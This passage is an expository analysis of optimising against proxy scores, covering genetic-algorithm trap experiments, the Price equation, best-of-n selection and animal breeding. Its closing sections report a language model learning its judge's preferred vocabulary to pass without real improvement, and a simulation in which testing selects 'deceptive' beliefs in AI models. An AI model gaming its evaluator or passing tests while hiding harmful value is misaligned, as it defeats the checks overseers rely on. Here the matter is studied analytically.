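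The measure also cannot predict difficulty unless somebody already knows the best candidates, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes. A designer can therefore use it to check a proxy on solved problems, but has to assume that unsolved problems are similar.

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, found a further weakness by constructing a problem that a genetic algorithm solves easily, even though the correlation between score and distance to the best string is almost exactly zero. The best string is all ones, and the score falls as the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string rises. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged but turns a string close to the best one into one far away, so the correlation cancels out. Altenberg also adjusted the scores so that a plot of score against distance showed no useful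 pattern.

Recombination can remove switches quickly. The strings 00001111 and 11110000 have one switch each, and cutting both in the middle and exchanging the halves gives 00000000 and 11111111, which have none. Altenberg ran a genetic algorithm 200 times at each string length, using recombination but no mutation:

| String length | Runs that found the best string | Average evaluations in those runs | Share of the space examined |
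|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 100% | 56,300 | about 0.3% |
| 32 bits | 93% | 164,000 | about 0.004% |
| 50 bits | 41% | about 1 million | about one billionth |

With mutation alone, the algorithm settled on strings that were half zeros and half ones and never found the best string. Single flips could reach it from there only by passing through strings with lower scores. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of switches, which is closer to how recombination moves through the space, the correlation became clearly negative and correctly predicted that the problem would be easy. Whether a score guides the search therefore depends on which changes the search can make, as well as on the score and the target.

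### Simulations of evolvability

In 2009 Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of which functions evolution can learn through small changes when its only feedback is an overall score. Fidalgo and Ye's *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) tested the theory on rules that take n on-or-off inputs and return true or false. The score is the share of inputs on which a candidate rule agrees with the target rule, minus the share on which it disagrees. Because this score measures the intended property directly, any difference in difficulty comes from how well it guides the search.

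In each generation, their program compared the current rule with slightly altered versions on 1,000 random inputs. It moved to a version that scored at least 0.01 higher or, if there was none, to one with about the same score. A run succeeded once its rule scored above 0.95 on 5,000 other inputs. They made 30 runs for each type of rule at n = 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50.

The easiest rules included monotone conjunctions, which return true only if every input on a chosen list is on. Runs on these rules succeeded after 1.0 to 1.2 generations on average at every size. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a long conjunction is false for almost every input pattern, so a run could pass the test without identifying any of the correct inputs. For example, two conjunctions that each require ten inputs, with none in common, are each true for one input pattern in 1,024, so they score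 above 0.99 against each other.

The same arithmetic may explain an odd result for conjunctions that can also require inputs to be off. They did well at most sizes, but at n = 10 they succeeded in only 80 per cent of runs and took 34 generations on average. Fidalgo and Ye attribute the dip to large flat regions in the search space. But two unrelated conjunctions of five inputs score only about 0.88 against each other, so many runs at n = 10 may have had to find the right inputs, while runs at larger sizes could pass without finding them.

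Majority rules, which return true if at least half of the relevant inputs are on, give better evidence of gradual progress. Their scores rose steadily, and the success rate fell to 60 per cent only at n = 50. When Fidalgo and Ye allowed only moves that raised the score, the search failed on majority rules in every run at n = 20 and above, because it needed sideways moves to cross flat stretches.

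Parity rules return true if an odd number of the chosen inputs are on, and they succeeded only at n = 5. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all input patterns, so every wrong rule has a true score of zero, whether it includes one wrong input or twenty. With five inputs there are only 32 possible parity rules, so an unguided search can find the right one by chance. With fifty there are 2⁵⁰, and the score does not distinguish rules that are nearly right from the other wrong ones.

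## The gopher-trap experiments on order and task alignment

Bit strings make it easy to separate order from task alignment, but a string of ones has no function of its own. Kamath and colleagues tested the distinction on small simulated machines that trap virtual gophers. The same nine parts determine both how deadly a trap is and how tidy its wiring looks. They ran a genetic algorithm with five fitness functions and compared its traps with traps drawn at random. Zhao and colleagues report the same runs, then send gophers through the resulting traps.

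The traps come from *The Gopher's Gambit*, in which Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues asked whether simulated animals live longer if they can recognise traps that somebody built deliberately. Their gophers judged each trap by its wiring, on the assumption that well-connected traps are dangerous, so structure served as a proxy for danger. Kamath and colleagues asked whether structure and danger still go together when a search builds the traps.

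### The trap and its two properties

Each trap is a grid of four rows and three columns. The door is the middle tile of the bottom row, with a blank floor tile above it and food above that. The other nine tiles form an arch around the gopher's path, up the left side, across the top and down the right. Each can be blank floor, a piece of wire or a laser gun, which the papers call an arrow. Wires and arrows come in three thicknesses and several rotations, so each of these nine tiles has 91 options, and there are 91⁹, or about 4.28 × 10¹⁷, possible traps.

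A trap works as follows:

1. The gopher steps through the door, and a sensor there sends a pulse out to the left and the right.
2. The pulse moves one tile per time step, but only through parts that join up and have the same thickness.
3. If the pulse reaches an arrow, the arrow fires, and its shot also moves one tile per step.
4. Meanwhile the gopher walks to the food at one tile per step, eats for between one and five steps, and walks out. It flees as soon as any arrow fires.
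5. A shot that hits the gopher kills it with probability 0.45 if the arrow is wide, 0.30 if it is normal and 0.15 if it is skinny.

*Lethality* is the probability that the trap kills a gopher that enters, divided by the highest probability any trap can reach. The program calculates it exactly. For each possible eating time it works out which arrows hit, combines their chances of killing, and then averages over the eating times. Two wide arrows that both hit kill with probability 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70, so a trap with a lethality of 1 still lets three gophers in ten escape. A single certain hit gives a lethality of 0.215, 0.430 or 0.645, depending on the thickness of the arrow. (The appendix to the first paper prints the maximum as 1 − 0.45², but the reported values fit only 1 − 0.55².)

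*Coherence* is the number of good joints divided by the number of tiles that hold a wire or an arrow. Two neighbouring parts form a good joint if their thicknesses match and their ends meet. Joints with the door count too, so a trap can have up to ten, with eight along the arch and one on each side of the door.

A trap with a wide arrow on each side of the door, both aimed at the gopher's path, has a lethality of 1, whatever the other seven tiles contain. If those seven are blank, the trap has two joints and two parts, so its coherence is also 1. If they hold unconnected parts, its coherence is 2/9, or 0.22.

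### The five fitness functions

| Fitness function | What it scores | Order | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; each trap gets a random number between 0 and 1 | No | None |
| Distance to a random trap | Tile-by-tile comparison with a template drawn at random | Yes | None |
| Lethality | Chance of killing a gopher | Yes | With lethality |
| Coherence | Good joints per part | Yes | With coherence |
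| Both together | Lethality and coherence, with a penalty for imbalance | Yes | With both |

It is unclear whether the distance function rewards similarity to the template or difference from it. Both papers print it as the share of tiles that differ from the template, which would reward difference. The project page by Kamath and colleagues describes it as giving higher scores to traps that share tiles with the template. The direction affects how much order the function has in practice. Two random traps have no tile in common with probability (90/91)⁹, or about 91 per cent. Under the printed formula, about nine random traps in ten would therefore have the top score, so the function would be almost flat.

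For lethality and coherence together, Kamath and colleagues used one score to choose parents and another to keep records. The score for choosing parents gives each trap one point, plus a point for every trap in the current population that it beats on both properties. A bonus of up to one more point favours traps that are unlike others with the same number of points. These scores depend on the rest of the population, so they cannot compare traps from different generations. For that, the team used a fixed formula:

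(lethality + coherence) / e^(2 × |lethality − coherence|)

A trap that scores 0.6 on both lethality and coherence gets 1.2, while one with a lethality of 1 and a coherence of 0.22 gets about 0.26. An extra penalty applies when the gap between the two properties exceeds a set limit.

### Results against blind sampling

Each run of the genetic algorithm described earlier evolved a population of 20 traps for 10,000 generations, and so examined 200,000 traps. Kamath and colleagues made 1,000 runs with each fitness function. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 traps uniformly at random and used the hand-designed traps from the earlier study.

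The random function and the distance function gave no advantage. The traps had almost the same spread of lethality and coherence as the blindly drawn ones. The other three functions did much better at raising their own scores:

| | Lethality | Coherence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in a run, on average | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average score in the population once it levelled off | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
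| Median generation of the best trap | about 100 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

All 1,000 lethality runs found a maximally lethal trap within about 500 generations. About 40 per cent of all the traps those runs examined had a lethality of 1. In the coherence runs, about 10 per cent of the traps had a coherence of 0.556, and higher values were too rare to be visible on the team's chart. Kamath and colleagues conclude that lethality is much easier to produce than coherence.

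Zhao and colleagues also point to a reason: lethal traps are far more common than coherent ones. At least 91⁷ traps, or one in 8,281, have a lethality of 1, but only about 26,700, or one in 16 trillion, have a coherence of 1. In a random sample of a million traps, they found that 2.27 per cent had a lethality above 0.5, but only 0.0037 per cent had a coherence that high.

Neither paper calculates active information from these results, but the figures allow a rough estimate. For maximal lethality, per-query success was about 0.4, against a blind chance of about 1 in 8,281, a gain of nearly 12 bits. For coherence above 0.5, it was at least 0.1, against a blind chance of 0.000037, a gain of more than 11 bits. By this measure, the coherence score guided the search about as well as the lethality score. The coherence runs ended with less impressive traps because their target was much rarer.

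The comparison changes again if the designer needs only one good trap. Blind sampling has an even chance of finding a maximally lethal trap within about 5,700 draws. The genetic algorithm took a median of 100 generations, or 2,000 traps, so it was only about three times as fast. A blind sampler that used all 200,000 draws and kept the most lethal trap would almost never fail. The search made a much bigger difference for coherence. By Hom and colleagues' count, about one trap in 100 million has a coherence of 0.75 or more, so 200,000 blind draws would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one, yet coherence runs averaged 0.75.

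Optimising for both lethality and coherence produced compromises. Kamath and colleagues report on their project page that, in an early set of 100 runs per function, the resulting traps were on average 35 per cent less lethal than those from the lethality runs and 22 per cent less coherent than those from the coherence runs. The later runs produced mostly traps with high lethality and rather low coherence.

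### What optimising one property did to the other

According to Kamath and colleagues, the lethality and coherence runs each left the other property much as it is in random traps, so optimising one property did little to produce the other.

In early results, 88 of the 100 traps from the coherence runs did not kill a single gopher in 5,000 simulated visits, and the average kill rate was 7 per cent. Random traps in the earlier study killed 1.9 per cent of the time. Optimising coherence may therefore have made traps a few times deadlier, but the estimate is shaky because only 12 traps killed any gophers. Traps from the lethality runs killed about 70 per cent of the time.

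In the other direction, we can estimate from the trap's rules how much selecting for lethality raises coherence. A random trap has about 0.8 good joints on average, mostly with the door, which gives a coherence of about 0.09. A maximally lethal trap has at least two good joints, and if its other tiles are random, its average coherence is about 0.24. The increase comes entirely from the two joints that fire the arrows, and further selection for lethality does not add to it.

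Zhao and colleagues call the correlation between coherence and lethality in evolved traps "almost non-existent", although they give no correlation coefficient. Their charts of the two properties support the narrower claim that coherence is a poor guide to lethality once it is above a very low level. Traps with no coherence are never lethal, and traps with very low coherence are never highly lethal.

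### Why a lethal trap needs only a little coherence

An arrow can kill only if the pulse reaches it, so every lethal trap has at least one good joint. An arrow right beside the door needs only one, so a nine-part trap can be lethal with a coherence of 1/9, or 0.11. In the experiments, traps with a coherence below 0.222 had only four lethality values: 0 for no hit, and 0.215, 0.430 and 0.645 for a single hit from each type of arrow. A deadlier trap needs two arrows that fire, which requires a second good joint.

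This short cut also explains why lethal traps are so common. Of the 91 options for the tile on each side of the door, one is a wide arrow with the right connection and aim, so a random trap has such an arrow on at least one side with probability 1 − (90/91)², or 2.2 per cent. That accounts for nearly all of the 2.27 per cent of random traps with a lethality above 0.5.

Once both arrows are in place, the other seven tiles don't affect the lethality score. Selection therefore doesn't remove stray parts from those tiles, and they stay full of them because only one tile option in 91 is blank floor. Coherence depends on every part, including those that don't affect what happens to the gopher. A trap reaches a coherence of 1 only if every part belongs to an unbroken chain that starts at the door, except in the few traps where a single chain runs all the way round.

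High coherence does not make a trap deadly. An unbroken chain may contain no arrow, or its arrow may point away from the path. Long chains also delay the shot, which must cross the path while the gopher is there. One evolved trap on the project page had neat wiring and two arrows, but one arrow was not connected to the door and the other faced the wrong way.

The two properties also differ in how well they survive breeding. When both parents have the right arrows on either side of the door, recombination passes on both arrows, though mutation destroys one of them in about two children out of nine. Kamath and colleagues note that coherence is more fragile because it depends on neighbouring parts matching. Changing one tile in a chain can break two joints, and cutting two parents in the middle of their chains can join parts that do not fit.

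Even so, the coherence score offers a smooth path to the perfect trap with two arrows and seven blanks. If the trap starts with seven stray parts, removing each one raises coherence, from 2/9 to 2/8, then 2/7, and so on up to 2/2. The genetic algorithm has trouble following this path. The first blank makes a trap only 12.5 per cent more likely to become a parent, while mutation fills that blank again in about 11 per cent of its children and adds a second blank in fewer than 1 per cent, so selection barely keeps up with mutation. The coherence score had both order and task alignment, so its failure to produce fully coherent traps reliably has more to do with how this algorithm varies and selects them. Kamath and colleagues suggest letting the algorithm change several tiles in a coordinated way.

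### Coherence as a warning sign for gophers

Hom and colleagues had good reason to trust coherence as a proxy. They compared random traps with 63 that people had designed to kill gophers. Although the designers did not aim for coherence, all 63 designed traps had a coherence of 1, while random traps almost never came close to that value.

Some of the gophers used this difference. They measured a trap's coherence and calculated how surprising it would be in a randomly assembled trap. If it was surprising at a significance level of 0.0001, they treated the trap as deliberate and stayed out unless they were about to starve. The other gophers could not judge traps and entered about 80 per cent of the time, or more often when hungry. Each gopher met up to fifty traps, of which a fifth on average were designed. Just over 11 per cent of the gophers that checked coherence survived all fifty, against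 0.4 per cent of the others. Hom and colleagues also tested gophers that avoided the same share of traps but chose them at random. These did worse, so the advantage of checking coherence did not come from caution alone.

Zhao and colleagues then gave both kinds of gopher the evolved traps, with 1,000 trials for each kind and each source of traps:

| Traps evolved for | Share the test judged deliberate | Gophers that ignored coherence | Gophers that checked coherence |
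|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0% | 21.8% survived | 30.8% survived |
| Lethality | 0% | Lasted about 5 traps | Lasted about 5 traps; lasers killed 99.2% |
| Coherence | 100% | Lasted about 17 traps; 73.5% starved | Lasted about 17 traps; 91.0% starved |
| Both together | 58.2% | Lasted about 4 traps; 11.9% starved | Lasted about 4 traps; 28.7% starved |

The check failed for both kinds of trap. Gophers walked into traps evolved for lethality because they looked haphazard, and went hungry outside traps evolved for coherence, which looked deliberate but were mostly harmless. The coherent traps also starved gophers that did go in, because their arrows often missed and scared the animals away from the food.

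Gophers that checked coherence did slightly better with random traps because they entered more often and so fewer starved, not because they spotted danger. They judged these traps safe, and lasers killed 50.5 per cent of them, against 37.6 per cent of the others.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a better statistical model, which estimated how often the genetic algorithm produces different traps. With this model, the test classified only 0.1 per cent of the coherence-evolved traps as deliberate, and still classified every designed trap correctly. But it also still classified every trap evolved for lethality as deliberate, because a better estimate of how unusual a trap's coherence is cannot help when the danger comes from two arrows among seven pieces of junk.

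Coherence predicted danger in the earlier study because people who set out to kill gophers happened to build coherent traps, while random assembly produced traps that were usually incoherent and harmless. The genetic algorithm produced coherent traps that were harmless and incoherent traps that were dangerous, so the correlation disappeared. A designer who validates a proxy on existing examples risks the same failure if the search generates candidates differently.

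### Whether order alone is enough

The distance function had order but no alignment, and it did no better than blind sampling, so Kamath and colleagues conclude more broadly that order is not sufficient.

The conclusion is correct, but the result follows from how they chose the template. The symmetry argument for bit strings also works for traps if each run draws a new template. Averaged over all templates, the search has exactly the same chance of examining a lethal or coherent trap as a blind search, whether the score rewards similarity or difference. Any deviation larger than sampling noise would have meant a fault in the program.

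As with bit strings, results vary widely around the average depending on the template. If the score rewards similarity, a run finds many maximally lethal traps only when its template is itself maximally lethal, which happens about once in 8,281 draws.

The lethality and coherence runs are a better test of the same conclusion. The coherence score is a plausible proxy for a working trap rather than a score drawn at random, and Hom and colleagues had already used it as a sign of danger. It has enough order for the search to increase coherence enormously, yet most of the resulting traps killed nothing. This result did not follow from symmetry, and different trap rules could have reversed it.

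### Häggström's claim about clustering

Häggström had argued that clustering largely explains why local search beats blind search. Kamath and colleagues present their result as contradicting him, but his explanation is about reaching high scores, while their experiment measured lethality and coherence, which the distance function does not measure.

To test his claim, we need to know how closely the search matched its template. The papers do not report this, but we can calculate it for hill climbing. Suppose the search replaces one random tile with a random option and keeps the change unless it reduces the number of matches. With k tiles wrong, the chance of correcting one at each step is k/9 × 1/91. Starting with all nine wrong, the search needs on average 819 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 2,300, evaluations to reproduce the template exactly. In the same number of blind draws, the best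 trap would usually match only two tiles. As Häggström says, clustering gives the search an enormous advantage, but the advantage is in finding the template.

The criticism has some basis in Häggström's wording. He allows the target to be any set of candidates, not only those with high scores. When he discusses evolution, his function measures fitness, but the target is the set of DNA sequences that produce complex creatures. Fitness differs from complexity, since bacteria are fit without being complex. A reader could take him to mean that clustering helps a search reach any target, and the trap experiments usefully correct that reading. But Häggström had already qualified the role of clustering in his footnote on the high peaks, and the gopher traps do not affect his case against Dembski.

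### How far the results carry over

The ranking of lethality and coherence depends heavily on the details of the grid, though the failure of random templates does not depend on the traps. Blank floor is one option in 91, so random traps are full of stray parts. If half the options were blank, tidy traps would be far more common. The two properties are weakly linked because the rules allow an arrow beside the door. Without that option, every lethal trap would need a chain of matching wires, and selection for lethality would also produce more coherence. A designer with a different machine would have to look for its short cuts before expecting selection for one property to produce the other.

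The genetic algorithm is also weak. It has a population of only 20 traps, gives a slightly better trap only a slight advantage, mutates every child and discards its best trap after each generation. An algorithm that kept its best traps, or left some children unmutated, might produce coherent traps much more reliably. This weakens another conclusion in both papers, that high coherence remains a plausible sign of deliberate construction because people produced it without trying, while the genetic algorithm did not reliably produce it. The experiments compare people with only one simple algorithm, on one small grid.

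## How far selection on a correlated measure moves the intended trait

Selecting gopher traps for lethality also slightly raised their coherence, although the search never scored coherence. Animal and plant breeders rely on side effects like this one, and a designer can use their mathematics to estimate how much selecting on a proxy will change the intended trait.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as:

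change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait z can be anything measurable. A candidate's relative fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution, and Δz is its offspring's average z minus its own. The covariance of w and z is the *selection term*, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The *transmission term* is the average of Δz weighted by fitness. In a genetic algorithm, it comes from mutation and recombination.

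Suppose a designer wants ones in the first four positions of an eight-bit string but scores each string by its total number of ones. Four strings reproduce in proportion to their scores, without recombination, and mutation flips one random bit in each child.

| String | Score (all ones) | Relative fitness | Trait (ones in first half) | Expected change from mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10001000 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
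| 11101000 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 10001110 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.25 |

The trait averages 2 among the parents. Weighted by fitness, it averages (0.5×1 + 1×3 + 1×1 + 1.5×3)/4 = 2.25, so the selection term is 0.25. The transmission term is about −0.06 because the fitter strings have more ones to lose. The expected average in the next generation is therefore about 2.19. In the runs that evolved coherent traps, mutation opposed selection in the same way but much more strongly.

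Selection alone raises the average score by 0.5 and the average trait value by 0.25. Among these four strings, the trait increases by half a point on average for each extra point of score. When fitness is proportional to the score, selection changes the average trait value by exactly this slope times the change in the average score. Gardner stresses that this kind of calculation holds even when a straight line fits the data badly.

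Critics have called the Price equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner replies that it is valuable for defining selection, not for forecasting evolution. A designer who wants a forecast needs more information, because the covariance may change in the next generation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the general equation cannot be used to follow a population through several rounds of selection.

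It can, however, describe per-query success. If z is 1 for candidates in the target set and 0 for all others, its average is the share of the population in the target. Altenberg, in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used the same device to track the share of candidates above a given fitness. For a target set, his version becomes:

share of the next generation in the target = average of φ + Cov(w, φ)

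For each pair of parents, φ is the chance that their child lies in the target, and w is their combined relative fitness. The search beats blind sampling in that generation only if the sum exceeds p. Success therefore depends on whether high-scoring parents produce children in the target, not on whether the parents are in it themselves. In Altenberg's example, the population already contains the only good string, and all other strings are equally bad. Selection makes more copies of the good string, but the new strings that recombination builds from it are no more likely to be good than random ones.

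### Best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n selection* draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Developers use it to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. A program scores n answers from the model, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this method with training the model's weights and revising its prompt, two other ways to optimise against a score.

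Suppose the proxy and the target are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and we measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Candidates with a proxy score of x then have an average target value of ρx. Averaging over all the scores the winner might have gives:

expected target value of the winner = ρ × mₙ

The factor mₙ is the expected highest score among n draws. It has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 100 this is 2.50, so if the correlation is 0.6, the highest-scoring draw is about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy and 1.5 on the target.

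| Candidates | Gain on the proxy | Gain on the target if ρ = 0.6 | Gain on the target if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 3.47 |

The benefit of adding candidates diminishes quickly, because mₙ never exceeds √(2 ln n), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. Improving the proxy often helps more. With 100 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 helps as much as increasing the number of candidates to about 7,000. A designer with an exact measure of the target would need only nine or ten candidates to match the 1.5 that the 0.6 proxy achieves with 100.

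These are averages, and individual winners vary. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.6, the winner is below average on the target about 4 per cent of the time. If the designer needs a candidate more than two standard deviations above average on the target, a candidate picked at random is good enough 2.3 per cent of the time and the winner about 28 per cent. At least one of the 100 candidates is good enough about 90 per cent of the time, so usually the sample contains a good enough candidate but the proxy selects one that isn't.

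Best-of-n doesn't improve per-query success, because it draws every candidate without using the proxy and then uses the proxy only to choose which one to return. It can also return only what the model generates, so a particular answer with a one-in-a-million chance on each draw has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being returned from 100 draws.

The figures assume normal distributions. If the scoring errors have heavy tails, the gain on the target can vanish as n grows, as Gui, Shao and colleagues show in *Whether or Where?* (2026).

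### When selecting on a proxy works better than selecting on the trait

Selecting on a proxy can move the intended trait further than selecting on the trait itself, if the trait is hard to measure well. Breeders want to improve an animal's *breeding value*, the part of a trait that it passes on to its offspring, but their measurements also reflect food, disease and luck. *Heritability* (h²) is the share of the measured variation that comes from breeding values. Its square root, h, is the correlation between an animal's measurement and its breeding value.

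Suppose a breeder selects on a proxy X to improve a target Y:

1. The breeder picks parents whose proxy measurements average i standard deviations above the mean. This number, the selection intensity, is about 2.06 for the top 5 per cent.
2. The parents' breeding values for the proxy then average i × h_X genetic standard deviations above the mean.
3. Their breeding values for the target average i × h_X × r_g above the mean, where r_g is the genetic correlation between the two traits. This is the *correlated response*, the expected gain in the next generation.

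Selecting directly on the target would give i × h_Y. Dividing one by the other gives:

correlated response / direct response = r_g × h_X / h_Y

The proxy is better when r_g × h_X is larger than h_Y. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* gives a fuller version from Falconer and Mackay that allows the selection intensities to differ.

If the heritability is 0.04 for the target and 0.36 for the proxy, and their genetic correlation is 0.5, then r_g × h_X is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and h_Y is 0.20. Selection on the proxy therefore improves the target 1.5 times as fast as direct selection. If the target's heritability were 0.25, h_Y would be 0.5 and selection on the proxy would be only 60 per cent as fast. When both traits have the same heritability, selection on the proxy can't be faster than direct selection, because a correlation is never greater than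 1.

The same reasoning applies to other noisy measurements. If an expert's quick rating correlates at 0.4 with an answer's true quality and an automated score correlates at 0.6, picking the best of 100 answers by the rating gains 1.0 standard deviation of quality, while picking by the score gains 1.5. The rating measures quality more directly, but its noise makes it less useful for selection.

In *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, Hegedűs, Leite and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 33,329 pigs whose tails and ears inspectors had scored for damage from 0 to 3. They predicted that selecting against tail damage would reduce it by 0.535 genetic standard deviations per generation, while selecting against the sum of tail and ear damage would reduce tail damage by 0.610. They predicted that ear damage would fall more under direct selection (0.783) than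 under selection against the sum (0.681).

For tails, the short formula wrongly ranks direct selection on tail damage above selection on the sum. The sum had a heritability of 0.061, tail damage 0.046, and their genetic correlation was 0.80, which gives a ratio of 0.92. But breeders can also use records of an animal's relatives, and the resulting predictions were 1.27 times as accurate for the sum as for tail damage. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.80 makes the two methods almost equal. The rest of the sum's advantage came from selection intensity, because the sum separated the best animals more clearly from the others. The top 5 per cent stood 2.14 standard deviations from the average on the sum, compared with 1.90 on tail damage alone.

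Small errors in the estimated genetic correlation can also decide comparisons between indirect and direct selection. In *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat*, indirect selection appeared to be 1.18 times as effective as direct selection for one of 24 traits, but the estimated correlation was 1.05, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 lowers the ratio to 1.12.

### Why the correlation erodes

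Selection changes the population in which the designer measured the correlation, partly through the *Bulmer effect*. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* describes this effect, in which selecting on a sum creates a negative correlation between its parts. To see how this weakens a proxy, suppose one die is a candidate's real merit, another is the scoring error, and their total is the proxy score. Over all 36 possible rolls, the dice are unrelated and the total has a correlation of 0.71 with merit. Among the six rolls that total ten or more, the correlation between the dice is −0.5, because a roll with less merit needs a larger error to qualify, and the total's correlation with merit falls to 0.5.

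Recombination can also weaken the correlation between a proxy and its target. If a gene that raises the proxy sits near a different gene that raises the target, offspring usually inherit both, but recombination separates them over the generations. In the simulations in *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses*, genetic correlations moved towards zero under every condition, fastest when the genes for the two traits were only loosely linked and slowest when the same genes affected both. A proxy that shares a cause with the target therefore stays correlated with it for longer than one that only tends to occur alongside it.

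The correlation between the selected measure and the intended trait erodes at widely varying speeds. *A Genomic Selection Index Applied to Simulated and Real Data* simulated selection on breeding values predicted from DNA markers. The predictions' correlation with the true values ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across four traits in the first cycle, and from 0.21 to 0.38 in the seventh. In a simulation of fish farming, *Genomic selection strategies to overcome genotype by environment interactions* found that the genetic correlation between performance in the breeding station and on commercial farms fell by only 0.11 to 0.15 over 30 generations. Breeders can slow the decay of marker-based predictions by measuring recent generations and dropping the oldest records, as *Erosion of estimated genomic breeding values with generations* recommends.

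New variation can break the correlation much more suddenly. Wahi describes an automated prompt revision that taught a language model the vocabulary its judge preferred. The judge then passed 80.0 per cent of the model's explanations, up from 23.1 per cent, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A correlation between passing and precision among earlier prompts would not have predicted this result.

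### A simulation of evolving alignment and values

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, used simulated selection to study what repeated alignment testing might do to a population of AI models. The simulation contains no real language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which the test rewards, and a true value, which stands for its effect on the world. The basic version works as follows:

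1. The program draws beliefs from a joint normal distribution in which signal and value have correlation ρ.
2. Each test question activates a few beliefs, and a model's fitness is the average signal of its activated beliefs.
3. A roulette wheel picks parents, with chances that rise exponentially with fitness. A parameter β sets how steeply.
4. Children copy their parents' beliefs exactly, and the cycle repeats.

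Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25 per cent at ρ = 0, about 10 per cent at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1.

Across 50 runs at each setting, the final test score stayed near 0.4 at every correlation ρ. The true value rose from about zero at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1, as the rule for normal variables would predict. The deceptive share fell from 35 per cent at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 1. Selection at ρ = 0 made deception more common than the initial 25 per cent because it removed beliefs with negative signals regardless of their value, and half of all beliefs with positive signals are deceptive when signal and value are unrelated.

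Stronger selection made little difference to the final true value, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 across all settings of β. Without mutation, the population could only settle on combinations it already contained, and a higher β made it settle sooner.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign ones with high signal and high value, neutral ones, and deceptive ones with high signal and negative value. When 10 per cent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 per cent. Eicher finds this rise troubling, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The clusters have some spread, so a belief from the benign or neutral cluster can also have a positive signal and a negative value.

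Under strong selection (β = 15), adding mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96 but did not improve the true value. With mutation, the true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. The Price equation suggests that selection on the signal has almost no effect on value, however strong it is, because the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, 0.7, and if the three clusters are equally common, the covariance between their average signals and values is about −0.01.

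In the last experiments, Eicher changed the test over time and compared the results with an unchanged baseline. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not raise test scores, and it lowered true value by 0.060. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation worked best. It cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same.

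Eicher's conclusion that the combination improved all three measures is too strong, because the test score only stayed level. The lower scores under the improved evaluator are also less serious than Eicher suggests, because the test score is only the proxy. A designer who cares about true value loses nothing when a more accurate test gives lower scores. The experiments also don't show which parts of the combination were necessary, because Eicher did not test them in pairs.

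### AIs that design their successors

In Eicher's simulation, children are copies of their parents with at most a few changes. An AI that designs its own successor could produce something very different from itself, and the transmission term could then outweigh selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants.

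In this model, fitness can decline towards zero if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, because there are no better successors to select.

Harris proves that fitness does converge to the highest reachable level under two conditions. Reachable fitness must have an upper limit, f*, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies. Suppose f* is 10 and η is 0.1, and consider locked programs with a fitness above 9.5:

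1. Some reachable program has a fitness above 9.5, say 9.6, and its locked copies multiply by 9.6 in every generation.
2. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5.
3. Unlocked programs with a fitness above 9.5 put at least a tenth of their offspring into locked lines, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9.
4. The locked lines above 9.5 therefore outgrow everything else. Over 1,000 generations, a growth rate of 9.6 against 9.5 multiplies their relative numbers by about 35,000.

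The same argument works for any threshold closer to 10, so nearly the whole population ends up near the maximum. The argument fails without the upper limit, because new programs with enormous fitness can keep displacing the older locked copies while many of their own offspring are useless.

A weaker safeguard gives each program probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This does not guarantee convergence, because average fitness can keep oscillating, but the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η × f*.

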